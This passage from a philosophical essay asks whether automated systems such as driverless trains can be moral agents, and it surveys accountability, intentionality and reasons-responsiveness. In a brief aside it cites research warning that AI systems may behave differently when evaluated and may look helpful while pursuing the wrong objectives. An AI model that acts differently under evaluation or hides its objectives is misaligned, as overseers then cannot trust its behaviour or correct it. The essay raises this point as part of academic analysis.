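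Accountable machines can still face a form of censure. Floridi and Sanders propose three degrees of it: people can monitor and modify the agent, disconnect it, or delete it without a backup. They compare these with the social disapproval, isolation and capital punishment that people have used on one another, and note that antivirus programs already repair, quarantine and delete files. A railway could likewise correct a door controller, take a train out of service or remove a faulty program from the whole fleet. Floridi and Sanders compare such measures to raising a river's banks, which does not punish the river. The comparison is apt, but it weakens the case for calling the train an agent, because people can correct a source of harm without thinking of it as an agent.

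Separating accountability from moral responsibility departs from the usual meaning of the words. According to *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, anything subject to moral standards is accountable for its behaviour under them, and "accountable" and "morally responsible" mean the same thing. Floridi and Sanders think this reduces all moral evaluation to questions of responsibility. They point out that parents evaluate what small children do before the children are responsible for it. That is true, but parents who tell a child that hitting is wrong usually hope she will come to understand why, while an engineer who adjusts a door controller has no such hope for the controller.

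### The people whom a level leaves out

Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, object that a system still has designers even when it is described at a level of abstraction that leaves them out. They accept that levels of abstraction are useful for particular purposes. But they think it dangerous to rely on such a level in questions of agency or responsibility, because it can hide the people who created and deployed the system. The passenger who thinks that her metro learned from overcrowding makes this mistake, because she overlooks the planner.

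Johnson and Miller also doubt that there is a hidden fact about whether computers are really moral agents. They compare the term "artificial agent" to an early technology whose makers and users have not yet settled what it is for. They think people are still deciding how to conceive of systems that behave independently, and should choose a conception that keeps those systems tethered to human beings.

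In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) distinguish the user's view of an agent from the designer's, and imagine a table that controls what the agent does. If the agent cannot modify its table, they argue, it is not a moral agent and its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. A conventional interlocking is close to this case. They hold that the designer keeps a strong responsibility even if the agent can rewrite the whole table, because she chose to build an agent that could. On this view, the engineers of a train that updated its own weights every night would still be responsible for what it learned.

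Floridi and Sanders were responding to the real difficulty that investigators cannot always find an individual to hold accountable for software. Teams write it, managers set its requirements, suppliers provide ready-made components, and maintenance continues for years. A learned obstacle detector also involves the people who collected and labelled its images. But a railway can decide who will answer for the detector before a train enters service. As *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* points out, people who release agents for which no human can fairly be responsible have decided to trust the learning algorithms and do without practices that assign responsibility.

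Floridi and Sanders can reply that they are identifying sources of moral harm, not assigning blame. The train can be accountable in their sense while its engineers are responsible in the ordinary sense. This answers the charge that their account logically excuses the designers. It answers the practical worry less well, because if an operator announced after a collision that the train was accountable, most listeners would think the operator was not.

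### Too many agents, or the wrong ones

Some critics think the account counts too many things as moral agents. Floridi and Sanders discuss SmartPaint, a coating whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure beneath it. They count the paint as an agent when it is described at a level that includes the vibrations but leaves out how the paint works. If engineers applied it to a railway bridge, its failure to reveal a crack could kill people, so on their account the paint would apparently be a moral agent as well.

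Brey (2014) proposes calling such things *moral factors*, meaning components of a network that have moral implications. The paint, the door controller and the planner's timetable are all moral factors on a railway, and investigators can examine what each contributed to an accident without calling any of them an agent. Brey thinks some future robots may be able to deliberate about morality and so resemble human moral agents more closely, though they would probably still lack important human features.

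The account can also classify the wrong part of a railway as a moral agent. Driving software that learns to save energy counts as one at a suitable level, because it adapts and can injure standing passengers by braking sharply. The fixed train protection does not count, because it does not adapt, although far more lives depend on it. The driving software would qualify even if it learned only about electricity and nothing moral, because the conditions require that it learns and that it can do harm, but not that the two are connected.

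Some recent writers therefore use the three conditions without concluding that they are enough for moral agency. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) treats them as increasingly demanding features of agency in general, and thinks it unlikely that any AI technology meets the higher threshold for moral agency. Fourie distinguishes moral agency from legal agency, which is a legal person's ability to change rights and duties by acting. Companies have legal agency in this sense. A legislature could in principle decide how the law should treat an automatic train without deciding whether the train is a moral agent.

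Another objection is that the account only renames safety engineering. Railways already measure dangerous failures, set limits on how often they may occur and withdraw equipment that exceeds them. Calling the limit a moral threshold and the withdrawal censure does not change how this work is done.

The new names have some merit. Floridi and Sanders note that the world chess federation can rate people and programs on the same scale, and wonder whether something similar is possible in ethics. A railway could judge drivers and automatic trains by the same measure, such as injuries at the doors per million stops, and could withdraw a dangerous train without first finding out whether anyone was to blame. But a common measure only compares how much harm drivers and trains cause. If a driver and a train both exceeded the limit, the railway would still have to ask what the driver had known and intended.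 It could not hold the train responsible unless the train also had intentional states, which Floridi and Sanders themselves require for responsibility.

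## Whether the system has beliefs, desires and intentions

Suppose one driver pulls the brake lever because a seizure jerks her arm, and another pulls it because she sees a child on the line. Both trains stop, but only the second driver has acted. She believed a child was there, wanted not to hit him and intended to stop, and she can explain her braking in those terms. The seizure caused the first driver's movement, but she had no reason for it.

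Most accounts of moral agency require intentional states, because a system's behaviour does not count as action without them. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, lists five conditions that philosophers usually place on action. The agent has an internal state that includes beliefs, desires and an "intending to act". The agent's body moves, and the internal state causes the movement. The movement has an effect in the world, and the effect falls on somebody whom it can help or harm. Johnson thinks computers can meet every condition except the one on the internal state. An automatic train can meet the other four, since a change inside its controller applies the brakes and a standing passenger may fall over. Whether the train has acted depends on whether the change in its controller involved beliefs, desires and an intending to act.

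### Three features of an agent

Gudmunsen uses Christian List and Philip Pettit's definition of agency. On this definition, an agent has representational states, which depict its surroundings, and motivational states, which specify how it requires those surroundings to be. It can also process the two together to intervene when its surroundings don't match what it requires. Engineers can test a control system against this definition by finding its stored values and seeing what they do.

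Train protection seems to pass. Its stored speed and position represent something, because they vary with the train's real speed and position. The speed limit functions as a motivational state, because exceeding it triggers the brakes. But all these states concern the train and its permission to move. In the braking case, nothing in train protection represents the object 220 m ahead, and if the movement authority extends beyond the object, the system will not stop the train from hitting it.

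Peleska's controller adds an obstacle detector, whose state varies with what is on the track. But only an obstacle's presence and distance affect the braking, so the closest thing the controller has to a belief is, for example, that there is an obstacle 220 m away, which would be true whether the obstacle was a person or a fallen tree.

The braking rule comes closer, because it weighs the probability *p* that the object is a person, and the harm *H* to that person, against the harm *C* to passengers. According to *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), a belief represents how the world is, while a desire represents an outcome to aim for, an order of preference among outcomes, or a value attached to each of them. On these definitions, *p* looks like a belief about a person, held with low confidence, and *H* and *C* look like desires of different strengths.

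The resemblance may still be superficial. *H* is the number 1, stored in a table. An engineer could use the same program and the same number to decide when to brake for plastic sheets that might damage the motors, and *H* would then stand for the cost of repairs. Philosophers who deny that computers have intentional states think such cases show that people supply the meaning.

### Searle's argument about symbols

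In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching some symbols with others by their shapes. People outside pass in questions, he follows the rules, and the symbols he passes out are as good as a native speaker's answers. He still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, or for any other intentional state.

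Some of Searle's critics argued that a computer could have understanding if it were connected to the world, as a train is by its cameras and brakes. Searle replied by imagining himself inside a robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from its camera and some of those he sends out move its limbs, but he doesn't know this. In a railway version of the example, a clerk sits in the train's equipment cabinet. She receives the number 0.05, finds that it is larger than 0.02 and presses a button, without knowing that this makes the train brake hard and stop. Searle would say that the train doesn't know this either.

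Other critics objected that the man in the room is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, disputed this in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). Everyone agrees that the man does not understand Chinese, but McCarthy contended that the process he carries out does, provided that certain other conditions for understanding are met.

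Searle infers that the process lacks understanding because the person who carries it out lacks it. McCarthy's reply shows that this follows only if a process cannot have mental states that the person lacks. The clerk's ignorance therefore does not rule out that the train has a belief about the track. To prove that it has one, McCarthy still needs to specify the other conditions and show that the train meets them.

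Searle's argument excludes any railway that would qualify as having beliefs, desires and intentions only because of its program. That covers every control system in use, but not all artificial systems. Searle thinks that human beings are machines that think, and that a manufactured machine could think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He leaves it to empirical research to discover which physical processes have those powers.

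### The intentions of designers and users

Johnson accepts that computers have a kind of intentionality. Designers build them to respond to certain inputs with certain outputs, and users employ those responses for their own purposes. In her example, a landmine kills a child many years after a war. Neither the designer nor the soldiers meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was in the field and why it exploded under her weight. Johnson concludes that artefacts are moral entities because people intentionally built into them a capacity to affect others, but that they are only components of human action and cannot be moral agents on their own.

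Johnson's account fits an automatic train well. Suppose the train brakes gently for an object with a 1% chance of being a person, and it hits and kills a person. Nobody intended that death, but the train braked gently because engineers set the threshold at 2% and an operator put the train into service. Johnson would say the same if the train had learned its threshold, because it would have learned the way people programmed it to. Her account does not depend on any view about consciousness or the brain, and it explains why a train is morally different from a falling branch without treating the train as an agent.

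Johnson's argument that computers lack intentions of their own is weaker. She imagines John and Jack, who both believe that Mary is about to do something terrible, want to stop her and see a gun within reach. John shoots her and Jack does not. According to Johnson, John freely formed an "intending to act". Two trains with the same software and readings would brake the same way. Engineers could make them differ by adding a random number to the calculation, but Johnson does not think unpredictable computers are free in the way humans are.

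A critic could reply that John may have been angrier or less afraid of prison, in which case the example does not isolate a free intending. Johnson admits that human freedom is somewhat mysterious and that people cannot know whether unpredictable computers resemble humans in the relevant respect. These admissions support uncertainty about whether computers could have intendings to act, but she concludes that computers can never be moral agents. Her argument also combines two criteria that are better kept separate, since a system might have beliefs and goals without being free.

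### Intrinsic and derived intentionality

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that machines have beliefs, desires and intentions because of where the meaning of their states comes from. A state has *intrinsic intentionality* if it is meaningful for the subject that has it. It has *derived intentionality* if its meaning comes from the people who design, use or interpret the system. A woman who thinks she sees a dog in a yard has a thought about a dog, and she is mistaken if no dog is there. Keshet says that a thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room is malfunctioning, not mistaken.

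Keshet uses this contrast to argue that language models cannot be morally responsible. These models calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually pick one partly at random. Keshet argues that random selection is not choice, because the model does not commit itself to what it produces or recognise its output as its own. He thinks the same is true of models that write out several lines of reasoning and then select one.

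Part of this argument does not apply to trains. Keshet says that a model trained only on text has no contact with the things that words refer to, and that models which also process images still tend to rely too heavily on text. A train's obstacle detector learns from pictures of tracks and responds to the track in front of it, so in this respect it has a better claim to having states about the world than a chatbot does. However, people labelled the training pictures, so they decided what would count as a person.

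The thermometer test is also hard to apply to a trained network. Suppose the detector classifies a crouching man as a plastic sheet. No part has broken, and the network is calculating exactly what its weights determine, so it is odd to call this a malfunction, but the output is still wrong. Keshet could answer that the output is wrong only by the standard of what the engineers wanted the network to detect, which would again make the network's intentionality derived.

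It is not clear what else a state needs to be meaningful *for* the train. If the train must experience something, the requirement is consciousness, which is a separate criterion. If the state must guide what the train does, *p* may already meet the requirement. Keshet rejects this second answer because he thinks a state can play the right functional role without meaning anything to the system. Functionalists deny this, so the distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality cannot settle the dispute by itself.

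*AI and World Models* (2026) goes further, claiming that language models contain no beliefs and that their apparent intelligence lies in how people interpret their outputs. People readily attribute minds to anything that converses with them, which is a good reason to distrust their first impressions of a chatbot. This warning is less relevant to a braking system because it does not converse with people.

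### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender of attributing beliefs to machines. Taking the *intentional stance* towards a system means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires. Gudmunsen quotes an example in which a laptop wants to print a document, discovers that the printer has no paper and hopes to attract its owner's attention with a bouncing icon. On Dennett's view, "wants", "discovers" and "hopes" apply to the laptop as literally as they would to a person.

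The intentional stance is more useful for some parts of a railway than for others. An engineer who knows the train's speed and braking rate can calculate where train protection will apply the brakes, so saying that the train wants to stop adds nothing. A learned detector's output is hard to predict from its weights, but an engineer who says "it thinks crouching people are luggage" can predict which test it will fail next.

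Language models are harder to treat in this way. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context can easily change what a model seems to believe, and that models often take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A detector with no text input cannot take on a role. Its apparent beliefs are narrower than a language model's and in some ways steadier, though a tiny change in an image may still reverse its answer.

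Critics reply that a way of talking can be useful without being true. In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins (2006) sets a stricter standard, requiring that people can explain the robot's behaviour *only* by ascribing to it a predisposition or "intention" to do good or harm. Taken literally, this would exclude every computer, because people could always explain its behaviour by its program instead. If Sullins means only that people have no other practical explanation, then whether the train has intentions would depend on how well engineers understand it, just as whether it is an agent does in Floridi and Sanders's account.

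List avoids this result by treating successful interpretation as evidence of intentional states. If describing the detector as having beliefs predicts its behaviour well, that suggests it has an internal state that works as a belief, but the state would exist whether or not anyone interpreted it. *Can AI systems have free will?* likewise treats whether AI systems have beliefs as a largely empirical question. Researchers can look for stable internal states that function as beliefs. On a train, they could alter the state that seems to represent a person and see whether the braking changes accordingly.

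### States that do the work of beliefs

Gudmunsen defends a functionalist view, on which an intentional state such as a belief is just an internal state with the right function. On this view, machines can literally have beliefs; it is not merely useful to treat them as if they did. Behaviourists care only about which inputs lead to which outputs, but functionalists also care about the state in between. A train that stopped for people because a remote operator secretly pressed a button would behave correctly without having the relevant state.

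Gudmunsen draws on Fred Dretske's account of representation. On this account, a representation is a state inside a system that carries information and that the system has built from information about the world. Dretske's example is a wolf that combines what it sees, hears and smells into a representation of an injured caribou. That representation then guides what the wolf does. A train does something similar when it combines camera and radar signals into an estimate of what is on the track and brakes accordingly. Gudmunsen thinks artificial systems routinely have beliefs and desires in this sense, though not moral ones.

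He argues that people can obtain evidence about a machine's intentional states, because most theories hold that such states depend on a system's structure, constitution or history, all of which people can investigate. Doubting that a machine has experiences is therefore no reason to doubt equally that it has beliefs. The argument is persuasive about evidence, but it does not show that functionalism is the right theory, since people can investigate a train's history and still disagree about whether having beliefs depends on that history.

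Gudmunsen also offers a tactical reason for adopting functionalism. If scientists discovered that beliefs require a structure found only in living brains, philosophers who had left the nature of belief open would struggle to defend machine moral agency. Functionalists could still reject, on conceptual grounds, the conclusion that machines can't have beliefs. He concedes that this reason may not be hugely appealing. It explains why functionalism is convenient for a defender of moral machines, but it is not a reason to believe functionalism.

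Gudmunsen acknowledges that teleosemantics is an important exception among theories of intentional states. It holds that a state gets its content from functions fixed by evolution. On this view, a wolf's states are about prey because such states helped its ancestors eat, but a train's states can't get content this way because it didn't evolve. A defender could replace evolution with design and say that the detector represents people because engineers built it to find them. But then the content would depend on the engineers' purposes, which brings the account close to Johnson's.

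*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of theories imply that language agents have beliefs and desires. A language agent is a program built around a language model that records its observations and plans in ordinary sentences. The paper allows that one kind of functionalist may disagree, because language agents work so differently from humans internally. The argument gives less direct support for attributing beliefs to a braking controller that stores 0.05, because the controller has nothing like a sentence. A language agent employed as a dispatcher would therefore be a stronger candidate for having beliefs than any of the trains.

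### Whether a thermostat qualifies

McCarthy wrote that even machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle argued that the theory behind this claim must be false, because the study of the mind starts from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not.

A thermostat seems to have List and Pettit's three features. A metal strip bends with the temperature, a dial sets the target temperature, and a switch turns on the heating when the two differ. Gudmunsen says a thermometer is not an agent but a robot vacuum cleaner is, because it has a goal, a map of the room and behaviour that it can adapt to the map. The thermostat falls between them. His full definition also requires adaptability, as Floridi and Sanders's does, and so excludes a simple thermostat. But adaptability is a condition on agency, and it does not explain why the bent strip is not a belief.

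Searle says a real belief can be true or false, strong or weak, nervous or confident, and rational or superstitious. Unlike the thermostat, the braking rule has an equivalent of strong and weak belief, since *p* can be 1%, 50% or 99%, but it has no equivalent of superstition. Even if a program resembled a believer in many more ways, Searle would not accept that it had beliefs, because he thinks beliefs depend on the causal powers of the physical system.

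Functionalists can distinguish beliefs from simpler states by how many different effects a state can have. The thermostat's strip operates one switch. A driver's belief that someone is on the track may lead her to brake, sound the horn and call the control centre, and if she were a paramedic looking for that person, it would lead her to do something else. It also combines with other beliefs, such as the belief that the rails are wet. By this measure, the braking rule's *p* is closer to the state of the thermostat's strip than to the driver's belief, because it only determines how hard the train brakes. Having beliefs is then a matter of degree, which functionalists can accept more easily than Searle can.

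### Measuring functional intentionality

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to measure how far a system behaves as if it had intentions. Their Functional Intentionality Test has five dimensions, based on how courts and philosophers infer intent from conduct. Evaluators give the system tasks, interrupt or mislead it, and score each dimension from 0 to 4. They do not need access to the software. The table applies the dimensions to a driverless train with the braking rule, using invented scores.

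| Dimension | What evaluators look for | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A stable goal that distractions do not displace | 3 |
| Foresight | Anticipation of consequences | 2, because it predicts where it will stop but not what follows |
| Volition | Actions that it starts without a prompt | 0 |
| Temporal commitment | Keeping to a plan despite interruptions | 3 |
| Coherence | Consistency between its steps and its goal | 3 |

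The overall score is the average, which here is 11/5 = 2.2. Chiappetta and Mahari divide the scale into five levels, numbered 0 to 4, with boundaries at 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6, so this train would be at level 2. They estimate that a program that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision might score about 3.0, which is level 3. The levels are meant to guide oversight. For example, an operator might require human approval for important actions at level 3, or reduce the system's memory or planning ability to bring it down a level.

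A high score would show that a system pursues goals persistently and in an organised way, which is useful for an operator to know before reducing supervision. It would not show that the system has beliefs in Searle's sense, and Chiappetta and Mahari do not claim that it shows consciousness or moral agency. Because the dimensions are weighted equally, a system that scored 0 on volition and 4 on everything else would average 3.2 and reach level 3, even though it never started anything for itself. Johnson, who thinks that an action requires the agent's own intending, would regard the lack of volition as decisive.

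Chiappetta and Mahari have proposed the test but not validated it. They do not yet know whether human raters would agree on the scores, and they warn that a system might behave differently under evaluation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) has already included the test in a compendium of criteria for AI agents, which shows interest in the test but does not show that it works.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that systems with the wrong internal objectives can still appear competent and helpful, so it examines internal representations as well as behaviour. A train that slows down near crowded platforms might have learned to protect people, or to save electricity by coasting into busy stations. It could score the same on a behavioural test in either case. Engineers would have a better chance of telling the difference if they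 could find out which internal states the slowing depends on.

### What an intention to spare a person would involve

An agent can want something without intending to do it. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adopts Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's definition of intention as "choice with commitment". On this account, intentions give an agent problems to solve and rule out conflicting intentions, and the agent keeps track of whether it is succeeding. The agent must also distinguish what is possible from what is actual, and believe that the outcome it intends is possible.

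To intend to spare the person in the braking case, the train would have to represent her as a person. A train that stops for every obstacle would stop for her just as it would for a fallen tree. The train would also have to represent the collision as something that could happen but has not happened yet. The braking rule does this only minimally, by representing the difference between hitting her and missing her as a single number, *H*.

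With this intention, the train would have to work out how to protect her, and braking is only one option. If it could not stop in time, it could sound its horn or alert the control centre. The intention would also rule out conflicting plans, so a late train would not speed up again to meet the timetable while she was still on the track. Train protection already blocks some commands from the driving software, but its purpose is to enforce the movement authority, not to protect her.

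Keeping track of success matters most when something goes wrong. If the rails were so wet that hard braking slowed the train no faster than gentle braking normally does, the train would not stop in time. A controller that only sent the brake command would not detect the shortfall, but one that intended to spare the person on the track would detect it and try something else. Peleska's controller tracks success to a modest extent, since it checks whether a distant obstacle has moved.

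Commitment is hard to build. Suppose fog makes *p* fall from 5% to 1% for half a second. A rule that uses only the current reading would release the hard braking. Engineers could add a timer that holds the brakes on for ten seconds, but the timer would also hold them on after the person had climbed to safety. A commitment to sparing her would have to continue through the brief drop in *p* and end when she was safe, so it would have to depend on a lasting representation of her.

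The train would not have to intend everything it expected to happen. A driver who brakes hard for a child knows that passengers may fall, but she does not intend them to. The braking rule cannot represent this distinction, because it only compares two harms, *H* and *C*, without marking one as the aim and the other as a side effect. If engineers added a goal, a set of plans and a record of progress, Gudmunsen would have little reason to deny that the train intended to miss the person. But they could build the same structure to protect the windscreen from branches, or give the person a high value only because a collision would close the line for hours.

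## Whether the system responds to moral reasons

Even a train that intended to avoid hitting a person would not be a moral agent unless it could respond to the moral reason for avoiding her, which is that a collision would hurt her. Almost every account of moral agency includes some version of this requirement. Philosophers disagree about how wide a range of reasons an agent must respond to, and about whether a machine that does what those reasons favour is really responding to them.

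### Recognising reasons and acting on them

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out the best-known account in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that a person is responsible for an act only if it came from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is her own. A *mechanism* is the process that leads to the act, such as deliberation or habit. Its responsiveness consists of *receptivity*, the capacity to recognise reasons, and *reactivity*, the capacity to act on them.

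A driver who is running late passes a gang of track workers too fast, although she knows that their presence is a reason to slow down. She would have slowed down if an inspector had been in the cab. Fischer and Ravizza would count her as reactive, because the mechanism behind her decision would have produced a different act in response to at least one good reason. They made this requirement weak so that people who give in to temptation are still responsible.

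Their standard for receptivity is higher. The reasons that a person recognises must form an understandable pattern, and some of them must be moral. A driver who saw one worker on the line as a reason to slow down, but not three workers, would fail the first requirement. A driver who responded to fines and bonuses but never to other people's safety would meet the first requirement but fail the second.

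The mechanism behind a driver's decisions is her own if she has come to see herself as the source of what it does and as a fair target for praise and blame. If a surgeon had secretly implanted the mechanism in her brain, it could respond to every relevant reason and still not be hers. This ownership condition matters most for deciding whether a designed system can be autonomous.

Under the braking rule, the train brakes hard when *p* × *H* > *C*, so its responses follow a fairly consistent pattern. It never brakes hard at a 3% chance of a person on the track and gently at 5%, as a tired driver might. But the rule accounts for at most two moral considerations, injury to the person on the track and injury to passengers.

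Two considerations fall well short of the "adequate" responsiveness that Gudmunsen requires, which means responding to roughly as wide a range of moral reasons as a typical adult does. Following Fischer and Ravizza, he presumes that anyone who can respond to one moral reason can respond to many. This is plausible for people, since a driver who cares whether a trespasser gets hurt will usually also see a reason to wait for a man with a walking stick, or to tell passengers the truth about a delay. The presumption is implausible for the braking rule because engineers can give it a number for injury without including anything about honesty.

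Some philosophers, including some who think that animals act morally, require less of a moral agent. A railway system might meet a weaker requirement within its own domain, but that domain includes more than braking. Dispatchers also decide whether to hold the last train for passengers from a late connection, and what to tell passengers after a suicide on the line. A system that responded only to injuries would miss most of the moral reasons that dispatchers deal with.

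Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, describes a program with a similar limitation. MedEthEx analyses dilemmas in medical ethics by weighing the duties to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm and do good. It learned from cases in which an ethicist had estimated how strongly each duty applied. It could not work out for itself which facts matter in a hospital room. Semler thinks a responsive system must notice moral considerations whatever task it is performing. A program used only to reduce railway delays would have to notice that a message about a late train also mentioned a passenger with chest pains.

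### Changing one fact at a time

Reasons-responsiveness depends on what a system would do if the facts were different, so engineers can investigate it by changing one fact at a time in a simulator. They have to start from cases where the change should alter what the system does. In the braking case, *H* is 1 and *C* is 0.02, so the train brakes hard for an object with a 5% chance of being a person. Replacing one possible person with five would strengthen the reason to brake, but the train would brake hard either way, so this case can't show whether the system responds to the number of people at risk.

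A better starting point for that change is an object with a 1% chance of being a person, for which the train brakes gently. If the object instead has a 1% chance of being five people huddled together, hard braking avoids an expected harm of 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, which is more than 0.02, so the train should brake hard. The same starting point works for a change from standing to seated passengers, where *C* might fall to 0.005 and a 1% chance of hitting even one person would justify hard braking.

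The other two changes both start from the 5% reading. In the first, an infrared camera shows that the figure on the track is a cold shop dummy, so hard braking no longer protects anybody. The dummy has to be distinguishable from a person, because a human driver would also brake for a perfect imitation. In the second, smoke is filling the tunnel, and stopping there would expose the passengers to it. Real railways plan for tunnel fires, but here the smoke stands for any danger that the designers did not foresee. The best response may be one that the braking rule doesn't allow, which is to slow down until the object is clearly visible and, if it is only plastic, continue to the next station.

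The table compares three systems. The fixed-rule train uses constant values of *H* and *C*. The learned system is a network that engineers have trained on pictures from the front of the train to copy how human drivers brake. The dispatcher is a hypothetical language model that reads reports from sensors and staff and instructs the train. Hard braking leaves only about 1.4 seconds to spare, so the simulator's clock would have to stop while the dispatcher decided. The table's entries are expectations based on how each system works, not test results.

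| Change | What the reasons favour | Fixed-rule train | Learned system | Language-model dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to dummy, from 5% | Gentle braking | Changes if the detector lowers *p* | Changes if the recordings included similar objects | Changes if a report mentions the dummy |
| One person to five, from 1% | Hard braking | No change | Changes if drivers braked harder for groups | Probably changes |
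| Standing to seated passengers, from 1% | Hard braking | No change | No change, because it cannot see the passengers | Probably changes if a report mentions it |
| Smoke in the tunnel, from 5% | Not halting in the smoke | No useful change | Unpredictable | May change |

Engineers could improve the fixed-rule train by multiplying *H* by the number of people on the track, and by fitting seat sensors so that *C* varies with the number of passengers standing. But each improvement works because an engineer recognised a reason and wrote its effect into the rule. The smoke is a better test of the system's own capacity to respond to reasons, because nobody has written a rule for it.

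A change in output can also mislead testers. Smoke might blur the camera image and reduce *p* from 5% to 1%, so that the train brakes gently. An observer might think the train had taken the smoke's danger into account, although harmless mist would have had the same effect. Testers therefore also need to make changes that should not matter, such as adding mist instead of smoke, changing the colour of a trespasser's coat or rewording a report. A system that responds to the danger of smoke should treat smoke and mist differently even when both blur the image equally.

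### A track manager with a choice of moral theories

Engineers might give a system a whole moral theory instead of adding moral reasons one by one. Rautenbach and Keet designed Genet, a file format for this purpose, in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020). A Genet file records on whose behalf the machine reasons, which kinds of being count morally, and whether the theory judges acts by their consequences. It also lists the theory's principles. One principle consists of the word "kill", a mark showing that killing is wrong, and a note of who is protected.

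One of their examples is a version of the junction case, in which an automatic track manager can switch a runaway train away from five people and towards one maintenance worker. Rautenbach and Keet worked out what the manager should do under four theories:

| Theory in the file | Argument | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy everyone's preferences | One death is less bad than five | Switch |
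| Egoism, which serves the company's interests | Five deaths make worse headlines and do more harm to profit | Switch |
| Christian divine command theory, based on the Ten Commandments | Switching is direct killing | Do not switch |
| Kantianism, which forbids using people as mere means | Switching uses the worker as a means | Do not switch |

Rautenbach and Keet wrote these arguments themselves. Genet only defines how to store a theory, and a separate reasoning program would have to apply it and classify acts correctly, which is difficult. For instance, the Kantian argument is doubtful because switching the train would save the five just as well if the worker were not there. Many philosophers would therefore say that his death is a side effect, not a use of him as a means.

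The utilitarian and egoist files lead to the same decision for different reasons, so someone who watched only the original accident could not tell which file the track manager was using. Changing one fact can show the difference. If nobody outside the company would hear of the accident, the egoist argument about headlines would fail, while the utilitarian argument would be unaffected. The egoist argument is also mainly about what benefits the company, which is not a moral reason in the ordinary sense.

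The reasons belong to the company under all four theories. In Genet, the agent on whose behalf the machine reasons can be a person, a family or a business, but not the machine itself. Rautenbach and Keet want the machine to decide as the company would, so that the company can bear the responsibility. If an employee replaced the utilitarian file with the Kantian one, the decision would reverse even though nothing at the junction had changed. A signalman may also change his moral views, but he can do so because he has found a reason to think they were mistaken.

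### The Moral Decision Machine

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser draw on the view that morality cannot be codified, meaning that no set of universal rules would let a morally uneducated person act correctly in every situation. If this is right, a moral agent needs judgement, which they think machines cannot have.

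Gudmunsen accepts for the sake of argument that morality cannot be codified, and responds by imagining a device called the Moral Decision Machine. Its designers have collected records of human moral decisions over hundreds of years, covering almost every kind of circumstance. Each record describes the physical facts, the people involved and what the decision-maker did. In a new situation, the machine finds a record that matches in all relevant respects and copies the recorded action. If the situation changes significantly, it searches again.

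A railway version would contain the decisions of thousands of drivers and dispatchers. In the braking case, it might find a driver who saw a similar shape in similar light, with a similar number of passengers, and copy her braking. No engineer would have to choose values for *H* and *C*. Gudmunsen argues that such a machine would respond to moral reasons about as well as people do, because those reasons depend on the facts it uses to match cases.

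He concedes that the machine could behave inconsistently. In his example, it is negotiating with a hostage-taker and first copies a cautious negotiator. When caution fails, the closest matching record is of an aggressive negotiator, so the machine suddenly plans to storm the building. He thinks this would look erratic but wouldn't make the machine morally incompetent. On a railway, the inconsistency could be more serious. If the train copied a driver who braked hard and then, after four seconds, one who braked gently, it would need about 223 m to stop. The object is 220 m away, so the train would throw its standing passengers about and still hit the object at about 9 km/h.

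No two situations are identical, so somebody has to decide which differences are morally relevant. Gudmunsen suggests adjusting how the machine matches situations until most people agree that it captures those differences. But this requires the designers to make moral judgements, even though they have written no moral rules. If they left out whether passengers were standing, a machine carrying standing passengers could copy a driver whose passengers were all seated. Gudmunsen could reply that people also rely on others to learn what is relevant, but a person can notice an omission without waiting for someone else to correct it.

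### Borrowed moral judgement

Gudmunsen does not think the Moral Decision Machine is a moral agent, because it depends on moral deference. Deferring on a moral question means treating someone else's judgement as sufficient, whatever other evidence there is. He borrows an example from the philosopher Alison Hills, in which Eleanor enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who says eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Many philosophers think there is something wrong with this even if the friend is right.

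Philosophers explain the problem in different ways. Hills thinks Eleanor lacks moral understanding and may not see that the conclusion also applies to chicken. Other philosophers think the problem is that people can seldom tell who is a moral expert. A third explanation is that Eleanor's new belief does not express her own values, so she is not autonomous in acting on it.

Gudmunsen thinks only the explanation about autonomy counts against the machine. He argues that it has enough moral understanding because it responds to moral reasons as well as people do. Since it is "morally blind" and has no better source than people, he thinks it is justified in relying on them, as a blind person is justified in relying on directions. But he argues that it is not autonomous, and so cannot be responsible, because its actions are not based on its own values.

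The claim about understanding is questionable. Hills thinks that understanding why something is wrong includes being able to explain it and to draw the right conclusion about similar cases. The machine could reproduce somebody's explanation and find the right answer about chicken, but it would do both by looking them up. Gudmunsen elsewhere says that moral agency requires *independent* sensitivity to moral reasons, which a group lacks if it only takes outside advice. By that standard, it is doubtful that the machine is responsive in the way moral agency requires, even apart from the question of autonomy.

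Gudmunsen suspects that many real systems defer too, including those that people control directly and those that learn from a supervisor's feedback. Systems that work from records of what people have said or done, including language models, are a borderline case. The learned braking system in the table would be a small Moral Decision Machine, because it copies drivers without access to their reasons.

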